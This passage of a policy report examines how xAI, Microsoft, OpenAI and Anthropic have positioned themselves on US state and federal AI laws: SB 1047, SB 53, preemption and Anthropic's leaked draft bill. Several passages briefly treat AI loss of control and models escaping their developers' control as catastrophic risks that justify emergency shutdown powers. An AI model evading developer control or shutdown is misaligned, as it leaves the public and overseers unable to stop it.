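xAI also could not have expected to stay below the bill's computing threshold for long. In June 2024 the Assembly committee estimated that the threshold was roughly ten times the computing power used for any existing model, so at first the bill would have covered no one. Epoch AI estimates that xAI has since trained more models above the threshold than OpenAI has. xAI would have been among the first companies to bear the bill's costs.

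One provision did favor xAI. The bill required companies that rent out computing clusters to check any customer who could train a covered model. This would have created work for Google and Microsoft, which sell cloud computing, but not for xAI, which had built its Memphis cluster for its own models. It would have had little effect on OpenAI, which would only have had to identify itself to its supplier.

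The Chamber of Progress, a trade group opposing the bill, told the committee that SB 1047 would entrench the largest existing developers and disadvantage newcomers. If that was right, Musk was endorsing a rule that helped OpenAI against his own company. His endorsement therefore comes closer to being credible evidence of sincere support than Anthropic's endorsement of the milder SB 53. But he gave it in a single post that included the word "probably", and he put no visible work into getting the bill passed or signed.

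### xAI's lawsuits against the states

Since December 2025, xAI has sued three states over AI laws. Lawsuits are a better guide to a company's priorities than posts on X, because the company has to spend money and state exactly what it objects to.

The first suit concerned AB 2013, a California law that Newsom signed in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, starting on 1 January 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI asked a federal court to block the law three days before that date, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". It argued that California was taking its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forcing it to speak in violation of the First. *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data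 Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) described the law as modest on its face, since the summaries need only be high-level.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. He wrote that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, which made it difficult to find that the company was likely to win, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), which criticises xAI's claims, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

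In April 2026 xAI sued Colorado over a 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems. The law aimed to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased results that disadvantage them because of traits such as race or sex. xAI argued that the law violated the First Amendment by restricting how developers design their systems and program answers on contentious subjects, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and other AI giants stand on regulation*.

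The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened in a challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). It argued separately that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, because Colorado was making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affected different groups while exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity.

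xAI got much of what it wanted in Colorado without winning a judgment. The court paused enforcement, and AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) describes a replacement bill that dropped the compulsory bias audits and disclosures and moved the start date to January 2027. By mid-July Colorado had repealed the original law, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*.

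The third suit, filed on 27 July 2026, challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph into a realistic nude. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives the penalty as $500,000 per violation. xAI, whose Grok generates images, called the ban an overbroad restriction on speech. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department again took xAI's side. On 4 September the court refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the ban passed to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling is therefore little evidence of whether the speech argument is sound. xAI appealed.

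None of the three laws is aimed specifically at frontier models, and xAI's business model explains the suits well. The company sells a chatbot and an image generator, and it would rather not describe what it trained them on. Rivalry with OpenAI is a weaker explanation, because AB 2013 binds OpenAI too, and a company trying to catch up might have welcomed information about the leader's training data.

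### Silence on frontier rules

Musk appears to have said nothing about SB 53, though he had reason to support it whichever motive he had in 2024. If he was worried about catastrophe, it was another chance to back a law on frontier AI. If he wanted to embarrass OpenAI, he could have done so in August 2025, when OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom for an easier way to comply.

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) still recorded "no public stance" for xAI on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or federal preemption. It recorded the same for OpenAI and Meta on SB 53, but of the three companies' chief executives, only Musk had endorsed SB 1047, the stricter bill that preceded it.

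Hendrycks may be part of the reason Musk backed SB 1047. The California Senate Rules Committee (2025) does not list the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, which co-sponsored SB 1047, among the sponsors or supporters of SB 53. If Hendrycks persuaded Musk to speak up in 2024, SB 53's sponsors may have had nobody as close to Musk.

Any position Musk or xAI took on the 2026 frontier bills, such as the one in Illinois, attracted little notice. Fast Company Middle East's survey of company positions that summer covers xAI's lawsuits but lists no xAI position on a frontier bill. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not match their companies' commercial conduct or stance on legislation. The institute supported SB 53, so it is not neutral, but its criticism of xAI is consistent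 with the company's lawsuits.

On the other side, xAI shared an early AI model with the federal government so that officials could evaluate its capabilities, Fast Company Middle East reported. This is the closest xAI has come since 2024 to the purpose of SB 1047, which would have made developers assess the dangers of their models before release. But it was a much smaller commitment, because letting officials examine a model does not oblige a company to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or accept liability. The federal government was also a friendly examiner, since its lawyers sided with xAI in two of the company's three cases.

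### Does Musk separate catastrophe from everything else?

Musk may want strict rules against catastrophe and very few rules about anything else. SB 1047 dealt with mass deaths and attacks on infrastructure, while the laws xAI has fought in court deal with training data, bias and fake nudes. xAI also signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice. Someone can fear an engineered pandemic and still think Colorado's bias law was a mistake, so on this reading the endorsement and the lawsuits do not conflict.

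Musk's stated concerns went beyond losing control of AI. In his post, he defended regulating any technology that might endanger the public, and a tool that undresses people in photographs endangers the public in a fairly ordinary sense. He also signed a 2023 letter that raised concerns about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control.

xAI's legal argument in California is also hard to confine to training data. If making a company publish a summary of its data is forced speech, then so, arguably, is making it publish a safety framework, as SB 53 does. Sokhansanj thought the complaint worth following partly for the constitutional arguments it previewed. A company anxious to protect rules against catastrophe would have had reason to leave the forced-speech claim out and rely on trade secrets.

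The later record favors the business-model explanation for xAI's conduct, but some real concern about catastrophic risk is still the best explanation for Musk's endorsement. The bill would have burdened xAI at least as much as OpenAI, and Musk had said similar things for a decade. Dislike of OpenAI may have made the decision easier. But his 2024 post turned out to be a poor predictor of further support, since he has not publicly backed any other frontier rule, even one as light as SB 53.

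## Why did Microsoft ask for a deepfake fraud law?

In the summer of 2024, while other AI companies argued about SB 1047, Microsoft was campaigning for laws against abusive deepfakes, the realistic fake images, recordings and videos that people make with AI. On 30 July it published a white paper on the subject, with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. Smith (2024) highlighted three requests in *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content*: a federal "deepfake fraud statute", a duty on AI providers to label synthetic content, and updated laws on sexual images of children and of adults who have not consented. He wrote that the United States needed new laws to stop criminals from using deepfakes to defraud the elderly and abuse children.

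An AI company that backs a law against fraudsters can appear to welcome regulation while avoiding rules on its own models. Knowing whom each proposal would burden and what Microsoft had said about rules for frontier models helps test whether it was doing this.

### Who would carry the burden

Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content* proposed modelling the fraud statute on the Truth in Caller ID Act of 2010, which punishes people who fake the number on a caller display to cheat somebody. The new offence would be "the knowing transmission of synthetic content with the intent to defraud", cause harm or gain something dishonestly. The Justice Department could prosecute, and state attorneys general could also bring cases. A company whose software produced the fake would not be liable unless it knowingly took part. Microsoft accepted that Congress could revise the existing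 fraud laws instead, but thought a separate statute would be more comprehensive.

The labelling duty would apply to any provider of a system that can make sophisticated audio or images, including Microsoft. Providers would have to attach provenance data, which records a file's origin and later edits. Microsoft also wanted a ban on deceptively removing these records, which would apply to social media platforms as well as fraudsters.

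Microsoft could easily have met the labelling duty. It already attached provenance records to images that OpenAI's DALL-E 3 made inside Microsoft products, and it had co-founded C2PA, the coalition behind the main technical standard for them. Rivals without such a system would have had more work, and the publisher of an open-weight image model could not stop users from switching the labels off. But Microsoft advised lawmakers not to write C2PA's standard, or any other specific tool, into law. A firm that mainly wanted to hurt its rivals would probably have asked lawmakers to require its own standard.

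On sexual images, Microsoft wanted penalties for people who knowingly make or share them, without requiring prosecutors to prove intent to cause distress. It also praised a House and Senate bill that would hold AI services liable but exempt those that make good-faith efforts to block such images. That exemption would protect Microsoft but leave apps that advertise fake nudes liable. Microsoft also asked for legal protection for itself and other companies when they test whether their models produce child abuse images, since the testing could otherwise break the law.

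| Proposal | Fraudster or abuser | Provider of the AI tool | Developer of the underlying model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake fraud statute | Criminal and civil penalties | No new duty | No new duty |
| Labelling | Ban on deceptively removing labels | Must label synthetic audio and images | No new duty unless it also provides the tool |
| Sexual images | Criminal penalties for making or sharing them | Liable under one bill, unless it tries in good faith to prevent them | No new duty unless it also provides the tool |

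None of these duties depended on how powerful a model was. Microsoft added that future tools for convincing impersonation would need stronger controls, but it did not propose any.

### Microsoft's record on frontier rules

A year earlier Microsoft had asked for much more. In *Governing AI* (2023), published that May, Microsoft called for a new government agency and licences for highly capable models. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, repeated the request to a Senate subcommittee in September and endorsed a licensing framework by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He said developers might have to give notice of large training runs and let outside experts test a model before release. Companies running the data centres for these models would also need a licence and have to check their customers. He argued the risks were too important, and their scale too uncertain,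 to leave to self-regulation.

The risk-view explanation fits this testimony, but so does the market-position explanation, because Microsoft is one of the largest cloud providers and could absorb the cost of a licence more easily than a small competitor. Smith acknowledged that Congress would have to think about the effect on open-source models, but did not say how a licence would work for them.

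SB 1047 contained several of the things Smith had asked for, including outside checks, safety testing and identity checks on cloud customers, but Microsoft did not support it. Ryan Harkins, a senior director of public policy at Microsoft, discussed the bill in Orrick's *SB 1047* (2024), a webinar the law firm held soon after the veto. He said the company had told Wiener that it "couldn't support the bill" because model safety belonged at the federal level. He also said that the science of measuring dangerous capabilities was not ready.

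Smith had treated uncertainty about the risks as a reason to legislate, whereas Harkins treated uncertainty about how to measure them as a reason for California to hold back. The positions are compatible if a federal agency develops the tests. But Congress had not created a licensing agency, and most of the federal work Harkins listed, such as the White House commitments, was voluntary.

Microsoft was willing to accept state rules on labels and on uses of AI, but not on the safety of frontier models. Harkins said it had publicly supported Connecticut's SB 2, the model for the Colorado law that xAI later challenged. According to TipRanks' *Tech Giants Like Microsoft (NASDAQ:MSFT) Back AI Transparency Bill*, it also joined OpenAI and Adobe in backing AB 3211, a California labelling bill from the same session as SB 1047. AB 3211 did not pass. Tom Kemp, who drafted the labelling law that Newsom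 eventually signed, told the Orrick audience that AB 3211 was much more prescriptive than his bill.

Microsoft registered no position on SB 53 in 2025, but the Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group to which it belongs, wrote to the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 21 August to oppose the bill. The year before, Harkins had described Microsoft as a prominent member of the group and called it "best in class". The letter does not prove that Microsoft itself opposed the bill.

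Microsoft does not appear to have taken a public position on any of the 2026 state frontier bills either. That February, it published a new version of its voluntary safety policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which covers dangers to national security and large-scale threats to public safety.

In July 2026 Smith complained that Washington had "regulation without transparent or complete rules". In June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and officials had then pressed OpenAI to delay the public release of one of its models. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reported that Smith thought the government was right to act against Anthropic's model and that frontier models needed assessment before release. He objected that officials had only one legal tool, which was not designed for this purpose,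 and that businesses could not plan without rules.

He was open about the commercial side, telling Nolan that foreign customers would not buy American AI services unless they were confident that the supply would continue. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models as well as its own, so a sudden government order against another company's model could interrupt Microsoft's business. Clear rules would help Microsoft even if its leaders did not fear AI.

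By October Smith was asking for more. The Jerusalem Post's *AI is less regulated than a carton of milk, Microsoft president warns* quoted him as saying that the law should require companies to write incident reports. Mills (2026), in *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith*, reported that he also wanted emergency brakes that can shut down a rogue system and independent, government-led evaluation before a product goes on sale. Compulsory evaluation would be stricter than anything in SB 53. But California and New York already required incident reporting, and Microsoft does not appear to have backed either state's law. Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft President Brad Smith Calls For 'Real And Effective' AI Safety Standards* (2026) linked concern about AI safety to recent security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

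### Where the other companies stand

OpenAI took a similar approach to Microsoft's in 2024, when it backed AB 3211 and opposed SB 1047. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 Mark Gray, the company's copyright policy counsel, told California legislators not to make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works were in the training data. He said lawmakers should focus on specific uses such as deepfakes. The hearing was about copyright rather than frontier rules, but Gray still presented a narrow law on misuse as a better alternative to a broader duty on developers.

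OpenAI then accepted a narrow law that would put duties on the company itself. In January 2026 it agreed with the child-safety group Common Sense Media to merge their competing proposals for a California ballot measure, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026). On 28 August OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in strong support of SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots. It accepted requirements to determine users' ages, deal with safety risks before offering a product to young people, undergo independent audits and limit targeted advertising.

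This was a bigger commitment than supporting a law against fraudsters. SB 53 contains no compulsory audits, and a company whose chatbot has many teenage users could lose a lot under a strict child-safety law. But OpenAI wrote that its ChatGPT for Teens already gave users aged 13 to 17 many of these protections automatically. It praised legislators for preserving "responsible uses of memory", the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations, and for treating AI differently from social media. The bill seems to have suited OpenAI's product fairly well by the time the company endorsed it.

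Anthropic has done roughly the reverse. It has lobbied states for rules on frontier AI, but WIRED reported in mid-2026 that it had run no comparable state campaign on subjects voters raise more often, such as lost jobs and chatbots' effect on children. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's relations with state governments, replied that the company was "eager to engage with lawmakers" on these issues and was already talking to them. Anthropic has also published proposals on job losses. WIRED made the same criticism of the other frontier companies, although OpenAI's work on the ballot measure is at least a partial exception.

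In the table, a company counts as backing a frontier rule only if it supported a specific bill or law. General calls for regulation do not count.

| | Has backed a specific frontier rule | Has not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Has backed a narrow harm or labelling law** | OpenAI in 2026 (supported SB 1119 and asked California to strengthen SB 53) | Microsoft (fraud statute and AB 3211, 2024); OpenAI in 2024 (AB 3211) |
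| **Has not, or its record is unclear** | Anthropic (SB 53, 2025); Musk (SB 1047, 2024), though xAI sued over a narrow harm law in 2026 | Google; Meta |

A looser test would move Microsoft to the left because of the licensing framework it endorsed in 2023. It would also move Google, because its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, called for a US-led global watchdog in July 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East. Google and Meta are in the bottom row only because their records on narrow laws are unclear, not because they are known to oppose such laws.

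### Was the fraud law meant as a substitute?

Some business groups do offer narrow laws as a substitute for regulating AI models. After the veto of SB 1047, the California Chamber of Commerce said it would support safety frameworks that did not regulate AI models themselves. Its *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommended "prohibiting certain applications and punishing bad actors" rather than regulating the development of the technology. OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 had similarly named deepfakes as a subject that states could safely take up.

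In the white paper, Microsoft makes recommendations about synthetic content and does not argue that a fraud law would make frontier rules unnecessary. In 2023 it had asked for deepfake labels and frontier licences together, but its emphasis then shifted. The 2023 proposals would have had a regulator oversee Microsoft's own business, while the laws it promoted most actively in 2024 mainly targeted other people's misuse of AI.

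Microsoft addressed the white paper mainly to Congress, which had no say over SB 1047, the California bill that the Assembly voted on four weeks later. The timing is therefore less suspicious than it first looks, and there were other reasons to publish that summer. A presidential election was three months away, and Biometric Update noted that a fake advertisement featuring Kamala Harris was circulating. The Washington Times (2024) pointed to a less flattering reason: Smith had testified to a House committee a month earlier about Microsoft's failures to protect its customers from security breaches. A campaign against fraud might have helped repair the company's reputation.

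Microsoft also took the campaign to Britain and the EU, where it could not have been a response to SB 1047. It issued a British version, and its *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content across the EU* (2025) appeared in March, when the EU's AI Act was already law. A fraud proposal could no longer stop European legislators from regulating frontier models, although officials were still working out the details of those rules.

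The companies' positions do not consistently show them backing narrow laws to avoid frontier rules either. Microsoft and OpenAI fitted that pattern in 2024, when they backed a labelling bill and did not support SB 1047. OpenAI no longer fitted it by 2026, and Anthropic and Musk never did. If this were the industry's standard approach, xAI would have had little reason to fight Minnesota's ban on fake nudes. However, that ban penalises the provider of the tool, and companies may simply prefer laws that punish someone else.

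Another, more innocent explanation is that fraud was already hurting Microsoft's customers. Microsoft described an employee in Hong Kong who joined a video call with deepfakes of his chief financial officer and several colleagues, then transferred $25 million to the criminals. It also cited a survey in which 37% of organisations had faced an attempted fraud with a cloned voice. The white paper also gives the $2.7 billion that Americans reported losing to impostor scams in 2023 and the estimated $28.3 billion that people over 60 lose each year to fraud, but these figures are less useful because they include crimes that involved no AI.

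Microsoft also had a commercial interest, since it was selling phone companies a tool to detect scam calls. A firm with worried customers and a product to sell them would have wanted a fraud law whatever it thought of SB 1047. The white paper is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft was trying to prevent frontier rules. Microsoft's refusal to support a bill that contained much of what Smith had requested a year earlier is better evidence of reluctance. Harkins's preference for federal rules explains that refusal only if Microsoft was prepared to press Congress for them.

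## Which companies want federal law to override state AI rules?

Harkins wanted the federal government, rather than California, to regulate the safety of frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic have also said they would prefer a federal law. That preference can mean two very different forms of federal preemption. Congress could cancel state AI laws without replacing them, which would leave companies with fewer duties than they have now, or replace them with a national standard, which might leave companies with more. A company that complains about a patchwork of state laws may have either in mind.

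### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, as part of a budget bill that President Trump was promoting. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the plan would have overridden every state AI law and replaced them with "essentially nothing", except for laws of general application, such as fraud statutes, which cover AI along with everything else.

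Anthropic publicly opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In June 2025, Amodei wrote in the New York Times that it was "far too blunt an instrument" because AI might change the world within two years. Without a federal plan, he wrote, the moratorium would leave the country with "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop", as quoted in Quartz. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on a transparency standard.

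Under the business-model explanation, Anthropic should have welcomed the moratorium, which would have freed it from state rules along with everyone else. But no state had a rule for frontier AI in force yet, and the one California was considering mostly required documents that Anthropic already published, so opposing the moratorium exposed the company to few new duties. It probably hurt the company more politically, since Amodei was attacking part of the president's most important bill.

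The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected preemption to return in a new form and "big tech companies" to keep pushing for freedom from state rules, but did not name them.

Supporters next tried to put a moratorium into the annual defence bill. The Institute for Law & AI thought this was unlikely to work and that passing an ordinary bill would also be hard. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Republicans were seven votes short, so they needed a proposal that at least seven Democratic senators could accept. Overriding state laws without replacing them with federal rules, or "preempt with nothing", had little chance of winning that support.

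### The White House tries again

In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that told two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to recommend a law to Congress. A speaker in a discussion published by Consumer Finance Monitor (April 2026) described the resulting three-page plan as very broad preemption combined with "very little in the way of federal policy". Though nominally a plan for a federal standard, it was close in substance to the moratorium that the Senate had rejected.

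The recommendation has no force unless Congress enacts it. Meanwhile, the administration has challenged state laws one at a time. For example, the Justice Department joined xAI's suits against Colorado and Minnesota.

### The Obernolte-Trahan bills

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill preempting state laws, and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Bullock, she wrote that she agreed because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was far better than earlier models at finding and exploiting security flaws.

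The discussion draft they released in June, the Great American AI Act, offered much more than the moratorium had. Frontier developers would publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Bullock found that these provisions came almost word for word from SB 53. Licensed private organisations would regularly audit the developers. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $100 million a year and the power to write detailed rules for the audits.

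Bullock thought this rulemaking power was the best part of the draft. Illinois's new frontier law also requires audits, but the state can't write rules to clarify its vague requirements, and the companies pay the auditors. He expected auditors there to compete by giving their customers as little trouble as possible. A federal agency that licensed auditors and could revoke their licences might prevent that. He also saw a gap in the federal plan, because a developer that hired an auditor and opened its records might be free to ignore the auditor's findings.

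In return, the draft would override, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Lawyers disagreed about which laws that phrase covered. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted that the override would not apply to what happens after a model's release, so laws on companion chatbots would survive, but that it could apply to the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock doubted that a court would limit the override to those three states' laws, because no existing preemption law used the phrase and judges would have no precedent to follow.

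He would have accepted what he called one-to-one preemption, in which stronger federal rules on audits, disclosure and incidents replace state rules on the same subjects. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as it stood, it would do more harm than good. A safety group told Roll Call that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised bill, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, gives the date as 23 July. According to a summary on the legislative tracker BillTrack50, licensed outside verifiers would continually assess the largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent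 catastrophic risk. The bill would override state laws that put new duties on developers for risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but states could still protect consumers and children.

That is close to the one-to-one exchange Bullock had asked for, and he called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in a statement published in *What They're Saying*, a collection from Lori Trahan's office. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on auditing AI, liked the bill but wanted a guarantee that state laws would survive until the federal replacements were ready. Without one, even a strong federal standard could at first preempt state laws with nothing in their place. The supportive statements Trahan's office collected come from think tanks and advocacy groups, and none come from AI developers.

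### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI expressed a general preference for federal rules in Kwon's and Lehane's letters, and has since made a detailed request for preemption. It published its own federal framework on 2 June 2026, two days before Roll Call reported the Obernolte-Trahan draft.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's critique of OpenAI's framework, found that the framework specifies preemption "far more fully" than the parts needed to make it work, including the thresholds, the methods of measuring risk and the bodies that would assess the models. Most of these parts do not exist yet, and OpenAI left much of the work of building them to policymakers.

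OpenAI was therefore asking for preemption with a federal standard, but most of that standard did not exist yet. Congress can cancel a state law in a sentence, whereas a testing regime may take years to build. If the cancellation came first, companies would have a period with no rules, whatever their intentions. However, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 in 2026, so its record that year is not simply hostile to the states.

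The positions of Google, Meta and Microsoft are less clear. Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, but opposing one state's bill is different from asking Congress to override all state AI laws. Microsoft has come closer to asking for that, since Harkins and Smith both wanted federal rules, but neither said what should happen to existing state laws.

| Company | Position on preemption | Type |
| --- | --- | --- |
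| Anthropic | Opposed the ten-year moratorium, June 2025 | Against preempting with nothing |
| Anthropic | Only if Congress passes a "rigorous" federal law, 10 June 2026 | With a strong standard |
| Anthropic | Circulated a draft that overrides state frontier laws, published 16 October 2026 | With a weaker standard |
| OpenAI | Federal government should regulate frontier models, 21 August 2024 | Unclear |
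| OpenAI | Federal framework with detailed preemption, 2 June 2026 | With a standard, much of it unfinished |
| Microsoft | Model safety belongs at the federal level, 2024; on overriding state laws, none found | Unclear |
| Google | None found | |
| Meta | None found | |

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's. It asked Congress not to preempt state law without "a rigorous federal regime that meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed" in the framework. Even then, Anthropic proposed that federal law displace state law only on the functions Congress had chosen to take over, such as testing models for catastrophic risk, and that courts resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. It also proposed that complying with the federal rules give companies no immunity from lawsuits, a protection that a purely self-interested firm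 would have wanted.

Reuters covered the statement the same day, and *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (Rozen, 2026) noted that Trump had been urging Congress to block such laws. Anthropic needed the president's support for any federal law. It was also in a dispute with the administration, which had put the company on a national security blacklist after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

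The framework would require far more than SB 53 does. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, if they also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover companies that invest heavily before they have many customers. The lower computing threshold would remove the doubt about whether Anthropic's models are covered.

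Covered companies would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Within six months of the law's passage, each would have to give an outside evaluator access to its most capable models and unredacted reports, and the evaluator would publish its own view of the risk.

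Anthropic also worried about companies picking the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the good ones to developers, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators. Penalties would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, whereas SB 53 caps them at a fixed amount.

The company had changed some of its positions since 2024. That year it had asked Wiener to narrow SB 1047's whistleblower protections, but now it wanted to protect contractors as well as employees. Its main objection to SB 1047 had been that the state could act over an inadequate safety plan before anyone was harmed. Now it proposed letting an agency block further releases if the risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, or if the evaluation was missing or badly done.

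Amodei explained the change in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework. He wrote that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed their target. Mythos had convinced him that it was time for binding regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He argued that regulators should block or reverse the release of a model that did not meet "high standards of safety".

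Anthropic left the power to block more open than the rest of its proposal. It listed several safeguards against abuse, such as requiring the agency to go to court for every order or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. It said these could be "mixed and matched", so a legislator could use the list to create either a strong regulator or a weak one.

### The draft that Politico published

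On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson confirmed it and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each lab and its frontier models. The labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

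Commerce could then try to stop the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

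The court would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators. It would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Transformer quotes him (Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

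Anthropic took the numbers from SB 53, the California law that requires companies to plan for risks of that size and write about them. The draft uses the same figures to limit when the government can stop a model, and it also requires the danger to be imminent. If evaluators found that a model could give a competent biologist real help with a weapon, but nobody knew of any plot, California's law would require the developer to address that risk in its published framework. Under the draft, Commerce might struggle to show that the danger was imminent, so it might have no case until somebody started building the weapon.

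Anthropic's draft would override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would therefore displace the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, which Amodei counted among Anthropic's achievements in his June essay. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place. The FRONTIER Act treats all these subjects in much the same way, but Hashim found that Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

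| Provision | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Anthropic's draft, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence and must meet standards | Register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Stopping a dangerous model | Commerce issues an emergency order | Commerce must win a court order |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incidents | Overridden | Overridden |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | No express bar | Barred |
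| State laws protecting children | Kept | Kept |
| Companies' security, escaped models and automated AI research | Weaker, in Hashim's view | Stronger, in Hashim's view |

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Hashim concluded that the draft seemed to put business interests ahead of safety. Besides his objections about the evaluators and the courts, he objected that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. With the state laws gone, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. He thought this was indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as the following year.

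Bullock repeated his warning that self-certified auditors would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits". He had made the same objection to the Illinois law in July, so he did not invent it to use against Anthropic. Calvin went further and said that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now for a court to block a frontier model. If he is right, Anthropic's bill would be worse than no bill on that question.

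By 19 October Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, had replied. He said the company had turned its framework into legislative language because lawmakers had asked what it would look like, and had shared the draft with a small number of offices. The draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted. He admitted that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it to clarify that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models.

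The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted much of the reply and argued with it point by point (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Cimino compared the court process to the way officials handle urgent workplace and chemical hazards. Mowshowitz answered that a court can sensibly weigh costs against benefits for those ordinary dangers, but a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards.

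Cimino said that the power to halt a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the bar must not be too high for anyone to use it. He noted that the thresholds came from California law and did not protect companies from liability, and said it was probably time to look at them again. Mowshowitz agreed that the thresholds had always been a compromise between people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher. He thought recent incidents had changed what the safety side could reasonably ask for.

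Cimino's argument on preemption was partly about winning votes in Congress. He wrote that some members have deep reservations about any AI law that does not also limit regulation, so a company that wants a federal law has to offer them some limits on state laws. Mowshowitz did not object to compromise in principle, but he did not think the draft contained the "very strong federal standard" that Cimino himself said was needed in exchange for preemption.

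Amodei later distanced himself from the text. He said that it went too far on state laws and that he had not read it.

### Does the draft undercut Anthropic's claim to sincerity?

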